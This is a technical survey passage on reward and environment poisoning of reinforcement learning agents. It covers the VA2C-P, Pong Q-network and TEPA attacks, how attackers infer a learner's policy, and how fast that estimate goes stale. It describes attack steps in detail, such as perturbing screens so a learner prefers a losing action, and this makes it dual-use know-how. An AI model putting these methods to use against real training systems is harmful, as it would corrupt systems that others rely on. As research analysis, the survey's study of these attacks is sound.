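The main experiments all used the white-box version. For the black-box version, the paper includes only one graph and a sentence describing the attack as "still effective, although worse than white-box poisoning due to the lack of knowledge". That explanation is plausible, since the two versions differ only in where they get the policy estimate. But the paper doesn't measure the replica's error, so we can't tell how sensitive the attack is to it.

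### How the black-box version did in another group's test

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the black-box version of VA2C-P in Sun and colleagues' code, with a PPO learner controlling a simulated swimming robot. They trained the learner for 600 episodes of 1,000 steps and repeated each experiment ten times. They compared VA2C-P with three versions of their own attack, which needs no replica and lowers the learner's reward when the learner acts too much like a fixed reference policy.

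| Attack | Average reward per episode | Change from clean training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.07 | – |
| Black-box VA2C-P | 25.49 | −15% |
| Random reference policy | 14.75 | −51% |
| Medium reference policy | 7.08 | −76% |
| Expert reference policy | −2.16 | −107% |

VA2C-P also took 7,049.5 seconds to compute its attack, while the rival attack took 135.7 seconds. The many trial updates probably explain much of this difference.

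The black-box version performed badly in these tests, but the tests cover only one environment and one learning algorithm, and were run by Xu and colleagues, who designed the competing attack. They note that PPO learned less well in this code than in their own. They also didn't run the white-box version for comparison, so part of the weakness may come from VA2C-P's one-round planning or its reward estimates rather than the replica.

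*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares its attack with VA2C-P in the white-box setting, again with PPO and the swimming robot. Its targeted attack, which uses no replica, was about as effective as VA2C-P and ran about 50 times faster. The researchers call the comparison unfair because VA2C-P had more knowledge and because they had to adapt their own attack to a different budget. Subtracting one experiment's result from the other's would not measure the disadvantage of using a replica, because one experiment tested an untargeted attack and the other a targeted one.

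### A replica of a Q-network

Behzadan and Munir attacked a deep Q-network, a learner that keeps two versions of its neural network. It trains one and uses the other, a frozen copy called the *target network*, to estimate the future values in its updates. It refreshes this copy at fixed intervals. The learner also stores its past experience and trains on random samples of it.

The attacker can change pixels on the game screen before they reach the learner, but it can't change the score. It knows the learner's reward function and roughly how often the learner refreshes the target network. It doesn't know the network's architecture or weights, although it can guess at the architecture from the type of input.

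Before the learner starts, the attacker trains a policy to lose at Pong by rewarding it with the negative of the score. It also creates a replica Q-network with random weights. Then, at every step, it does the following:

1. It observes the learner's state, action and reward, and the next screen.
2. It looks up what the losing policy would do on that next screen.
3. It calculates a small change to the pixels that makes the replica's target network rank this action highest.
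4. It trains the replica on the altered screen and shows the same screen to the learner.

The attacker refreshes the replica's target network at the interval it estimates the learner uses. If the change also works on the learner, the learner bases its update on the value of the losing action and gradually comes to prefer that action.

Behzadan and Munir tested whether a change designed for one network works on another. They took snapshots of a Q-network during training and drew 100 pairs of consecutive states from its memory. They tried to make the network prefer a randomly chosen wrong action by altering these states with two standard methods for fooling neural networks, FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) and JSMA (the Jacobian saliency map algorithm). JSMA succeeded every time, while FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations of training. When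 they tried the same changes on a second network that had learned from the same memory, more than 70% affected it too.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of a replica in either paper, but the test was easy. The second network had a similar architecture to the first and learned from the same experience, whereas the attacker has to guess the architecture. Behzadan and Munir also report that the changes "affect" the second network, but they don't say whether it chose the intended action, which a targeted attack requires, or just a different one.

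The 70% figure shows that a replica can be useful without having the same weights as the learner. Behzadan and Munir note that two similar networks end up with different weights even if they train on the same observations, because of random initialisation, exploration and the randomness of the training procedure. Most of the altered screens still worked on both networks. For this attack, the replica only has to respond to an altered screen in the same way as the learner. VA2C-P's replica has to do more, because the attack uses it to predict how an update will shift the learner's action probabilities.

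In the full attack on Pong, the learner's score quickly fell below that of an undisturbed learner, and the learner kept losing for the rest of the experiment. The experiment had no white-box attacker for comparison, so it didn't measure how much the replica's errors weakened the attack.

The method, which is the older attack mentioned in the first section, did much worse against policy-gradient learners. It usually failed when Sun and colleagues tried it on learners with random policies in CartPole and LunarLander, with the target policy "always go right", even though they allowed it much larger changes than VA2C-P needed. They gave the attacker the learner's true parameters to make it a stronger rival, so an inaccurate replica can't explain the failures. They blamed the random policies. A deep Q-network also acts at random early in training, but less and less as training goes on, and Behzadan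 and Munir say that their attack relies on this decline.

### How far can a replica drift?

Neither paper tracks the replica's error. The bound below, which is a short derivation and not a published theorem, shows how that error could behave. Let $\theta_k$ be the learner's parameters in round $k$, $\tilde{\theta}_k$ the replica's, and $e_k$ the distance between them. Both receive the same batch. The distance in the next round then depends on how the learner's update rule changes the existing gap and on any difference between the replica's update and the one the learner would have made from the same parameters.

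Suppose that one update on the same data can multiply the distance between two sets of parameters by at most $L$, and that the replica's update differs from the learner's by at most $x$. By the triangle inequality,

$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + x.$$

Applying this repeatedly gives, for $L \ne 1$,

$$e_k \le L^k e_0 + x\,\frac{1 - L^k}{1 - L}.$$

If $L$ is less than 1, old errors shrink with each update and the bound settles at $x/(1-L)$. With $L = 0.9$ and $x = 0.01$, it settles at 0.1 wherever the replica started. If $L$ is greater than 1, old errors grow. With $L = 1.05$, the same $x$ and an initial distance of 0.1, the bound reaches about 3.2 after 50 updates. About 1.1 of this comes from the initial distance and the rest from errors added during those updates. Over the thousand updates in Sun and colleagues' experiments, an $L$ of 1.05 would multiply the initial distance by more than 10²⁰,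 making the bound too large to be useful.

Both values of $L$ can arise in the softmax example. With two actions, a step size of 0.5 and action probabilities near 0.5, an action that earns 0.4 more than the learner's average multiplies a small gap between replica and learner by about 0.9. An action that earns 0.2 less than average multiplies it by about 1.05. The gap changes because whichever of the two gives the action a lower probability makes the larger update. That update is towards the action after an above-average reward, which narrows the gap, and away from it after a below-average reward, which widens the gap.

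So an attacker who lowers rewards may make its replica less accurate, at least until the learner's average adjusts. Raising rewards has the opposite effect. There is no such simple formula for large neural networks, and nothing guarantees that $L$ stays below 1.

The initial distance $e_0$ and the yearly-looking trickle of new error $x$ have several sources:

- **Unknown initial weights.** These determine $e_0$. They can also add to $x$ in later rounds if the learner has a critic of its own, because the critic's unknown weights influence every policy update.
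- **Random seeds.** Many training procedures make random choices during an update, such as the order in which they process the records. A replica with a different seed makes different choices.
- **Unseen mini-batches.** A learner that trains on random samples from a memory may use records that the replica doesn't use in that round. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem when they extended VA2C-P to SAC, an algorithm of this kind, by letting the attacker alter the sampled mini-batch itself. A learner could also hide its samples on purpose.
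- **A wrong update rule.** If the learner's update moves its parameters by 0.05 and the attacker assumes a step size that is 20% too small, this mistake alone contributes 0.01 to $x$.

Several of these probably affected the Pong attack. The attack's replica started from random weights and, in the published algorithm, trained on each observation as it arrived, while the learner trained on random samples from its memory.

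The estimation error concerns action probabilities, so a distance in parameters doesn't measure it directly. In the softmax example, suppose the replica's preference for staying, measured as the difference between the two logits, is too high by 3.2. If the learner really stays with probability 0.5, the replica puts it at 0.96, an error of 0.46. If the learner really stays with probability 0.993, the replica puts it at 0.9997, an error of less than 0.01. Parameter distance is even less informative for neural networks, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the policy. A growing bound on $e_k$ therefore means that the replica may have become inaccurate, but it doesn't show by how much.

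The black-box version of VA2C-P does not detect such drift. It trains the replica on the learner's recorded actions but never checks how likely the replica was to choose them. For example, if the replica moves with probability 0.5 and the learner moves only twice in a hundred steps, the recorded actions are already evidence that the attacker's estimate is wrong.

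## How well can the policy be inferred from the learner's behaviour?

Building a replica of the learner requires its update rule, which an outsider often doesn't know. But every action the learner takes is a sample from its policy, so an attacker who can see states and actions can estimate the policy from them alone. The estimate is accurate in states where the learner has acted often, but a successful attack tends to send the learner to states where it has acted less often and the estimate is worse.

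### Counting actions

The simplest method is to count. If the attacker has recorded $n$ visits to a state, and the learner took action $a$ on $n_a$ of them, the estimated probability of $a$ is $n_a/n$. Suppose the policy stayed the same during those visits and the learner has $k$ actions to choose from. The expected total variation distance between the estimate and the true policy in that state is then at most

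$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{n}}.$$

This bound comes from a short derivation using the variance of a frequency, not from a published theorem about poisoning. With two actions and 100 visits, the bound is 0.05. Halving it requires four times as many visits.

Suppose a batch of 1,000 steps contains 990 visits to state B and ten to state A. The bound is about 0.016 in B and 0.16 in A. The expected error averaged over the learner's visits is below 0.02, so an attacker that looks only at the average won't notice how little it knows about A.

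Rare actions cause a further problem. Suppose the learner moves from A with probability 0.02. In ten visits, the attacker has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one move. If it sees exactly one, it estimates the probability as 0.1, which is five times the true value even though the error in total variation distance is only 0.08. VA2C-P's reward estimate divides by this probability, so it would give the recorded move a fifth of the weight it should have.

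### Behaviour cloning

Counting is useless when states hardly ever repeat, as in LunarLander, where position and speed vary continuously. *Behaviour cloning* instead trains a model, usually a neural network, to predict the learner's action from its state. It chooses the model's parameters $\varphi$ to maximise the total log-probability of the recorded actions:

$$\max_\varphi \sum_t \log \hat{\pi}_\varphi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

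If the model has a separate entry for each state and action, the solution is exactly the observed frequency of each action in each state. A neural network shares information between similar states, so it can estimate the policy even in a state that the learner has never visited. The accuracy of this estimate depends on whether the learner behaves similarly in states that the network treats as similar.

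The training objective also puts little weight on rare states. Let $d(s)$ be the share of its time that the learner spends in state $s$. On average, the model's loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by

$$\epsilon = \sum_s d(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\hat{\pi}(\cdot|s)\bigr).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the estimated one. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance in state $s$ is then at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/(2d(s))}$. This bound is also derived from textbook results. With $\epsilon = 0.005$, it is about 0.07 in a state where the learner spends half its time, but 0.5 in a state where it spends 1%.

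The attacker can test a cloned policy by holding out some records of the learner's behaviour and measuring how well the clone predicts them. But the held-out records, like the training records, cover only states the learner visited, so the test doesn't measure the clone's accuracy in other states.

### How an attack can spoil its own estimate

Suppose the attacker's estimate is exact in state B and off by 0.5 in state A, where the learner spends 1% of its time. The average error over the learner's time is 0.005. If the attack then draws the learner towards A until it spends half its time there, the average error rises fiftyfold to 0.25, even if the estimate for B stays exact. Neither the learner's policy in A nor the attacker's estimate of it has changed.

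An attacker with a target policy often wants this kind of shift. For example, the fast adaptive attack of Zhang and colleagues begins with the farthest target state, which usually has the fewest records. An attacker that followed the same order using a cloned policy instead of the Q-table would have to make its first and most important changes where its estimate of the learner's policy was least accurate.

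The problem partly corrects itself, because a learner in A produces new records there. After 25 visits, the bound for two actions falls to 0.1. However, the attacker has to use some of its budget before it gets those records. The learner also trains on these visits, so its policy in A starts to change just as the attacker begins to observe it.

How long an attacker's records of behaviour stay valid depends on the type of learner. A tabular Q-learner changes an entry only when it takes that action in that state, so old records from state A remain valid however long it goes without visiting A. If the learner uses a neural network, those records can become outdated even without a visit, because an update based on data from state B can change its behaviour in A.

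### An attack that takes the policy as its input

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, tested a training-time attack, TEPA, using an inferred policy. (Their lead author, Hang Xu, is not the Xu whose group tested VA2C-P.) The attacker is a controller that changes the learner's environment at regular intervals. In each cycle, called an *attack epoch*, it chooses a change based on the learner's current policy and the changes it has already made, lets the learner train for a fixed number of steps, and then looks at the policy again.

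The learner navigates a small simulated grid whose cells have different elevations. The chance of moving from one cell to the next depends on their relative elevation, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The attacker wants the learner to take a particular path to its goal, so it changes elevations to make that path attractive.

The controller learns when to make which change by reinforcement learning, with a cost that it tries to keep low. For attack epoch $i$, the cost is the average, over the learner's states and actions, of

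$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_i(s',a'|s,a)\,\|\,P^*(s',a'|s,a)\bigr).$$

Here $P_i$ gives the probabilities of the next state and action under the learner's current policy in the altered landscape, and $P^*$ gives them under the target policy in the natural landscape. Each is the probability of the next state multiplied by the probability of the next action, so the logarithm splits the cost into a part for the altered landscape and a part for the policy. An attacker who flattens every obstacle may get the learner to the target policy sooner, but this increases the landscape part of the cost.

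Calculating this cost requires the policy and a full model of the environment. The attacker therefore trains its controller on a *proxy agent*, a practice learner whose algorithm and policy it knows and which it can restart at will. Once trained, the controller no longer needs the cost, but it still needs the real learner's policy as an input. If that input is wrong, the controller may choose a change that suits a different learner.

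In the white-box tests, Xu and colleagues measured success as the share of target states in which the learner chose the target action. TEPA reached 95%. Of two reward-poisoning attacks from Zhang and colleagues, the version that includes the fast adaptive attack reached 85% and the version without it reached 40%. All three attackers read the learner's internal state, so the comparison doesn't test how well an attacker can infer the policy. The attacks also have no common budget, because TEPA changes elevation and the other two change rewards. In her later thesis, Xu gives almost 100% for TEPA and the same 85% and 40% for the other two attacks.

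In the next tests, the attacker knew the learner's policy but not its algorithm. The attacker trained one controller on each of three proxies: a Q-learner, a Sarsa learner (which is similar but updates using the action it actually takes next) and a Monte Carlo learner (which updates at the end of an episode, using the total reward). Each controller then attacked all three kinds of learner, and every combination passed 80% within 3,000 steps. The controller trained on the Q-learner transferred best and the one trained on the Monte Carlo learner worst, which Xu and colleagues attribute in part to how much each proxy explores. A proxy that explores more exposes the controller to a wider range of policies, so fewer of the real learner's policies are ones that did not occur in its training.

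### Compressing behaviour into a few numbers

When the policy is also hidden, TEPA infers it with two neural networks. An *encoder* compresses a stretch of the learner's behaviour into a short list of numbers, called an *embedding*. A *decoder* predicts the learner's action from the embedding and a state. The controller receives the embedding in place of the policy.

To train the networks, the attacker takes two different stretches of behaviour, $x_1$ and $x_2$, from the same attack epoch. It encodes $x_1$ and asks the decoder to predict the actions in $x_2$. The objective is

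$$\max_{\omega,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2} \sum_{(s,a)\in x_2} \log f_\phi\bigl(a \mid s, f_\omega(x_1)\bigr),$$

where $f_\omega$ is the encoder and $f_\phi$ the decoder. Because the decoder has to predict actions the encoder didn't see, it doesn't help to memorise $x_1$. The embedding has to capture what the two stretches share, which is mainly the policy that produced them.

The decoder is a form of behaviour cloning, but one model covers many policies, which can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose the attacker knows that the learner stays in A with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and considers the two equally likely. Three stays in a row make the first policy 729 times as likely as the second. An attacker who relied only on counts would need many more visits to estimate the probability so precisely. If policies that stay in A also stay in B, the attacker can also learn about the policy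 in B from the same three records, even if the learner hasn't visited B.

The saving in observations depends on the real learner resembling the policies used to train the decoder. Suppose every training policy acted the same way in states A and B, but the real learner stays in A and moves in B. After seeing the learner stay in A a few times, the decoder will predict with high confidence that it stays in B too. If the attacker had instead counted the learner's actions in each state, it would at least have seen that it had no records from B.

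The networks in the experiment were very small. The encoder took 20 numbers and produced an embedding of five. If each state and each action is represented by one number, the input held ten state-action pairs. Ten pairs can't cover every cell of even a four-by-four grid, so the method must have relied on regularities across policies. The paper doesn't report how accurately the decoder predicted the learner's actions.

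### Why was the attack slower with an inferred policy?

Xu and colleagues trained a controller on a Q-learning proxy, then used it against a Sarsa learner and a Monte Carlo learner whose algorithms and policies were hidden from the attacker. The attack eventually did as well as the white-box attack, but its success rate rose more slowly. The researchers attribute the delay partly to the time the attacker needs to collect data on the learner's behaviour and infer its policy.

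The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. In the white-box runs, the attacker trained its controller on the same kind of learner that it then attacked, so these runs involved no transfer, as Xu notes in the thesis. In the black-box runs, the attacker had to infer the policy and also face an unfamiliar algorithm, so the delay combines both effects. The thesis adds a test on a Q-learner, which removes the change of algorithm if the proxy was again a Q-learner. However, Xu discusses all three learners together and gives no separate figure for the delay.

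A cleaner test would run one controller, trained on one proxy, against one learner, giving the controller the true policy in half the runs and the inferred policy in the other half. Xu and colleagues ran experiments with both the true and the inferred policy, but compared the inferred-policy runs only with the white-box attack.

The equal final success also does not show that the policy estimate was accurate. Once the attacker has made the target path the best one, a learner that keeps exploring and improving should find it whatever the attacker believes. The thesis shows a poisoned landscape in which the target path runs downhill from start to goal while the other routes are rugged. A controller with a poor estimate of the policy might have produced a similar landscape, but later or with larger changes. Feeding the controller a random embedding would have tested this, but the paper includes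 no such test.

The task also made the policy easier to infer. A learner that spread 3,000 steps evenly over 16 cells would visit each cell almost 190 times. Xu and colleagues call the environment "quite simplistic".

### Inferring the policy and the environment together

TEPA's attacker still knows the environment, which it needs to compute the cost. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022) removed this requirement in *Spiking Pitch Black* with what they call a double-black-box attack. The attacker can change certain settings of the environment, such as elevation or wind, but doesn't know how they affect the next state. It sees only the learner's states and actions.

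The encoder now produces a single embedding, $z$, for the policy and the environment together, and learns it through two decoders. One predicts the learner's next action from the next state and $z$. The other predicts the next state from the current state, the current action and $z$. As in TEPA, the attacker encodes one stretch of behaviour and tests the predictions on another.

Since the attacker can no longer calculate TEPA's cost, it uses the embeddings. It encodes examples of the behaviour it wants to get a target embedding $z^*$, and then minimises

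$$c_i = (1-w)\left(1-\frac{z_i\cdot z^*}{\|z_i\|\,\|z^*\|}\right) + w\,\frac{\|e_i-e_0\|}{\|e_{\mathrm{limit}}-e_0\|}.$$

The fraction in the large brackets is the *cosine similarity* of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The other term measures how far the attacker has moved the environment's settings $e_i$ from their natural values $e_0$, as a share of the largest change allowed. The weight $w$ sets the balance between the two terms.

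This cost doesn't measure the estimation error. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the embeddings (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a similarity of 1 even if the decoder maps them to different policies. A change in wind can also alter the embedding when the policy stays the same. And since $z$ summarises the states in the learner's recorded behaviour, it may hold little information about the policy in other states.

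In a grid world, Xu and colleagues compared the new attack with white-box TEPA. They trained and tested both on Q-learners, so a change of algorithm can't have affected the comparison. They called the success rates "comparable" but showed them only in a graph and gave no figure for the gap. Training the new controller took 83,066 seconds, compared with 69,537 for TEPA. During the attack, inference added only about 2% to the running time.

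So in this small environment, hiding both the policy and the environment did little to hinder the attacker. However, the attacker needed a lot of training. With $w = 0.1$, training converged within 300 attack episodes, each a new attack started from the beginning. With $w = 0.5$, which favours smaller changes, it took 800 episodes.

In the second environment, LunarLander, the attacker controlled the wind and tried to make the spacecraft hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps instead of landing. The attacker changed the wind once every 80 learner episodes. A deep Q-network reached almost 100% similarity to the target within two attack epochs, and a PPO learner passed 90% within three. A vanilla policy-gradient learner took up to ten epochs, which the researchers attributed to its slower updates.

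These figures are weaker evidence than those from the grid world. Xu and colleagues had no white-box attack to compare with in LunarLander, so they couldn't measure how much the missing knowledge weakened the attack. They also counted an attack as successful if the cosine similarity, computed with the attacker's own encoder, exceeded 90%. If that encoder missed a difference between the learner's behaviour and the target, the attack would still count as successful. Learned and target behaviour overlap closely in the paper's plots, but the plots use the same embeddings. Xu and colleagues state that the poisoned learners followed the target paths in the natural environment, but they don't give the hovering times, which would have been an independent check.

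Xu points out that the deep Q-network's similarity to the target fell towards the end of the first attack epoch. She takes this as a sign that its policy was drifting away from the target and that the attacker needed to act again. A controller that acts every 80 episodes can't respond to such drift between actions.

### A guarantee for imitation when the data keep changing

None of these experiments measures how close the inferred policy was to the true one. A theorem by Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, is more relevant, although it concerns a test-time attack. Their attacker controls one player, the *adversary*, in a two-player game and tries to beat a victim whose policy is fixed. They worry that what the adversary learns from past games may not carry over to situations in which it hasn't yet seen the victim. So they train a third policy, the *imitator*, to predict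 the victim's actions, and they pass its predictions to the adversary.

The imitator learns by *generative adversarial imitation learning*. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the imitator's states and actions from the victim's, and the imitator learns to make them harder to distinguish. Unlike a cloned policy, the imitator plays the game during training, so the discriminator can detect when a small mistake leads the imitator into states that the victim would avoid.

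The difficulty is the one described earlier for A and B. The states in which the attacker sees the victim depend on how the adversary plays, and the adversary keeps changing. Let $\pi^\alpha$ be the adversary's policy while the imitator trained, and $\pi^{\alpha*}$ its final policy. The objective $\phi$ measures how well the imitator does. Bui and colleagues prove that the difference between the imitator's score against the final adversary and the best achievable score is at most

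$$2K \max_s \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi^\alpha(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi^{\alpha*}(\cdot|s)\bigr)}.$$

As the adversary settles on its final policy, the divergence goes to zero and so does the bound. The guarantee assumes a stable adversary in that the bound need not shrink if the adversary never settles.

The constant $K$ depends on the size of the rewards and the range of the discriminator's output, and it grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discriminator's output lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the discount factor is 0.9, then $K$ is about 594. With a divergence of 0.0001 in every state, the bound is about 12, while the objective can vary by about 54, ignoring a small term that rewards randomness. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 raises the bound to about 1,300, but the objective can vary by only about 540, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

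Even a small bound wouldn't show that the imitator matches the victim. The theorem concerns the score and assumes that training has found the best imitator and discriminator for the earlier adversary. It doesn't account for errors from having too few records. The theorem's version of the objective also rewards the imitator for making the adversary lose. According to Bui and colleagues, this turns the imitator into a stronger version of the victim. That may make it a better training partner, but an attacker who wants an accurate policy estimate would have to leave out this reward.

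Their experiments suggest that predictions of a fixed victim are useful. In a simulated sumo match between humanoid robots, an adversary with a plain imitator won 73% of games, compared with 36% for the best earlier method. When the researchers hid the victim from the adversary's own observations, it still won 69%, while the earlier method's adversary won 1%. But in a game where the adversary had to stop the victim from running past, the adversary with the plain imitator won 58%, compared with 68% for the earlier method.

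### What breaks when the learner keeps updating

An attacker can improve its model of a fixed victim as it drives the victim into new states, because the records it gets there stay accurate. But a learner's policy changes during training, so older records become inaccurate. Suppose half of the attacker's records from A come from a time when the learner stayed with probability 0.9, and half from after an update that lowered this to 0.7. A model that fits all the records will give 0.8, which is 0.1 too high, and collecting ten times as many records in the same proportions won't reduce the error.

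The theorem compares two adversaries against the same victim, so it doesn't cover this error. It also wouldn't be enough for the attacker to stop changing its tampering, because as long as the learner updates, it will visit different states and behave differently in the old ones.

Bui and colleagues consider a victim that isn't fixed. If the adversary trains against victims whose divergence from the true victim is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, they bound the resulting change in the adversary's best achievable reward by a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In their rock-paper-scissors example, the victim always plays rock during training, so the adversary learns to play paper. If the victim then switches to scissors, the adversary loses every game.

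The example is worse for the adversary than the theorem suggests. The theorem compares the best rewards an adversary can get by adapting to each victim. Those rewards are equal for these two victims, because an adversary that knows the victim's move can win every game. The adversary in the example loses because it uses its strategy for the old victim against the new one, as an attacker with an outdated policy estimate would.

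An attacker can avoid some of this by discarding old records, but that leaves fewer visits to each state. The counting bound on the error doubles when the number of visits falls to a quarter.

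## How fast does an estimate go out of date?

When an attacker estimates the policy by counting actions, including older records reduces sampling noise but makes the estimate more out of date. The attacker does best with a limited window of recent records, which should be shorter the faster the learner's policy changes.

### The best window for one state

Suppose the learner has $k$ actions in some state, and its policy there changes by at most $v$, in total variation distance, from one visit to the next. The attacker counts the actions on the last $n$ visits. The newest record comes from the current policy, the one before it from a policy at most $v$ away, the one before that from a policy at most $2v$ away, and so on. On average, the records come from policies less than $vn/2$ away. Adding the counting bound from the previous section gives

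$$\text{expected error} \le \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{n}} + \frac{vn}{2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the bound is smallest at

$$n = \left(\frac{\sqrt{k-1}}{2v}\right)^{2/3}.$$

This is a short derivation, not a published theorem about poisoning. With two actions and $v = 0.0005$, the best window is 100 visits. The noise term is then 0.05 and the staleness term 0.025, for a total of 0.075. If the policy changes eight times as fast, the best window shrinks to 25 visits and the total doubles to 0.15.

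| Visits in the window | Error bound, $v = 0.0005$ | Error bound, $v = 0.004$ |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.106 | 0.150 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| 400 | 0.125 | 0.825 |

In this example, a window that is too long raises the bound more than one that is too short. If the attacker keeps using 100 visits after the learner speeds up, the bound is 0.25 instead of 0.15. If the attacker uses 25 visits while the learner is still slow, the bound is 0.106 instead of 0.075.

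The attack itself can make the policy change faster. If tampering lowers the probability of staying in a state from 0.9 to 0.1 over 200 visits, the policy changes by an average of 0.004 per visit. If the attacker chose its window while the learner was changing slowly, its estimate will be worse just as the attack starts to work.

### How this compares with the theory of drifting distributions

Statisticians have studied the same trade-off without reference to poisoning. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift*, split the error in the same way and prove that if a distribution over $k$ outcomes moves by at most $v$ per sample, the best window has a length of order $(k/v^2)^{1/3}$ and the error is of order $(kv)^{1/3}$. These match the formulas above up to constant factors. In the worst case, no other way of using the records, including weighting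 old ones differently, improves on this order.

Mazzetto and Upfal show that if the policy keeps changing, the worst-case error stays at the same order on average, however long the attacker observes. This error scales with the cube root of the learner's rate of change, so it halves only if the learner changes eight times more slowly.

Their theory assumes independent samples, but a learner's actions aren't independent, because it trains on its past actions. The simple bound above still holds if the learner draws each action afresh from its current policy, because the sampling errors of different visits are then uncorrelated, even if earlier actions influenced the policy. The published lower bounds are harder to extend to this case.

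An error bound based only on the largest change per step can also be much higher than necessary. Mazzetto and Upfal give the example of a distribution that reshuffles a small share of its probability at every step but stays close to where it started. Suppose the probability of staying varies between 0.70 and 0.75. It can change by up to 0.05 per visit, so the formula gives a window of about five visits and an error bound of about 0.35. An attacker who knew this range could average thousands of visits and be off by little more than 0.05.

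Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total amount of change instead. In their problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses one of $K$ slot machines whose average payouts vary over time. The *variation budget* $V$ caps the sum, over all $T$ rounds, of the largest change in any machine's average payout. Their strategy throws away everything it has learned and starts again after every

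$$(K\log K)^{1/3}\left(\frac{T}{V}\right)^{2/3}$$

rounds. With two machines and an average change of 0.0005 per round, it restarts about every 177 rounds. If the payouts change eight times as fast, it restarts about every 44. The best possible loss, compared with always choosing the best machine, is of order $(KV/T)^{1/3}$ per round, up to a factor that depends on the logarithm of $K$. Both the window and the loss therefore depend on the rate of change in the same way as in the attacker's problem.

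The constants don't transfer to the attacker's problem, because the gambler sees only the payout of the machine it chose and has to give up reward to learn about the others. An attacker who observes the learner sees an action at every visit, whatever the attacker does. The variation budget also allows a long calm period followed by an abrupt change, so the estimate can be badly wrong just after the change even if its average error over the whole run is small.

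An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013), gives a similar result for minimising a function that changes over time. If the variation budget grows in proportion to time, no method can bring the average loss down to zero.

### Choosing a window without knowing the rate of change

The formula for the best window requires $v$, which an attacker usually doesn't know. Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, gives a method that chooses the window from the records alone. It tries the most recent 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on records, and compares each window's estimate with those from shorter windows. If two estimates differ by more than sampling noise could cause, the distribution has changed, and the method stops lengthening the window. In theory, not knowing the rate of change adds only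 a very small term to the error.

The method also estimates the noise from the data instead of assuming the worst case, which lowers the noise bound for a confident learner. If the learner stays with probability 0.95, the noise over 100 visits is at most about 0.022, instead of the worst-case 0.05. With $v = 0.0005$, the best window is then about 57 visits and the total bound is about 0.043.

However, the constants in the proof are too large for an attacker with few records. With a failure probability of 5%, the method allows for so much noise that it can't detect any change until the shorter window holds roughly a thousand visits. An attacker choosing between 25 and 100 visits would have to use a test that allows for less noise and give up the guarantee.

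### Batches and rarely visited states

The assumption that the policy changes a little at every visit is an approximation. In the training loop that Sun and colleagues describe, the policy changes only between batches, so records from the newest batch are still current. The attacker only has to decide whether to include older records in the estimate.

Suppose the learner has two actions, and each update changes its policy in a certain state by at most 0.05. If each batch contains 100 visits to that state, the attacker's error bound is 0.05 using only the newest batch and 0.06 using the newest two. If each batch contains only ten visits, the bound is 0.158 using the newest batch, 0.137 using the newest two and 0.141 using the newest three. The attacker should then combine two batches, but its error bound is still almost three times as large as with 100 visits per batch.

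A neural network's policy can change even in states that don't appear in recent batches, an effect that *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls *churn*. The attacker has no fresh records for those states. If the last visit to a state was five updates ago and each update can change the policy there by 0.05, the attacker's estimate may be off by 0.25 just because it is out of date.

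### How fast do real learners change?

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured the change in two learners' *greedy policies*, which always take the action with the highest estimated value. Both learners play Atari games. The total variation distance between two greedy policies in a state is 1 if their preferred actions differ and 0 if they don't, so the average distance is the share of states in which the preferred action changes. A single update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a variant of the deep Q-network, and in about 6% for R2D2, a larger learner with a memory.

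An estimate of the policy goes out of date much faster than specialists expected. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy policy in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number was about one.

DoubleDQN takes only about four actions between updates, so an attacker can't collect a useful batch from one fixed policy. Sampling noise is a smaller problem, because DoubleDQN explores on only about 1% of steps for most of training. One record usually reveals the preferred action in that state, but that action may soon change.

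An estimate from five updates ago could be wrong in fewer than the 45% of states that these figures add up to, because a state's preferred action can switch back. If every state had two candidate actions and switched between them with probability 0.09 at each update, the preferred action would differ from that of five updates earlier in about 31% of states. If all the switching took place in a fifth of the states, the difference would level off at 10% of all states. Some of the measured change probably reverses, since about 5% of preferred actions still changed per update late in training, when performance had stopped improving. To know how quickly an estimate goes out of date, an attacker would need the distance between policies several updates apart, which can't be worked out from the change per update.

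The rate also depends on the type of learner. Schaul and colleagues found that when classic planning methods solved small problems with a table instead of a neural network, the policy accumulated a total change of only about 1 over training. They also constructed tabular examples with much more change. Still, poisoning experiments in grid worlds may make policies look easier to track than they are in deep reinforcement learning.

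A learner's behaviour can also change more slowly than the network it is training. In one experiment, Schaul and colleagues made DoubleDQN choose actions with its target network, which it refreshed only every 120,000 frames, or about 7,500 updates. An attacker could learn this behaviour accurately between refreshes and still misjudge how the next update would change the network being trained.

### Do limits on update size keep an estimate fresh?

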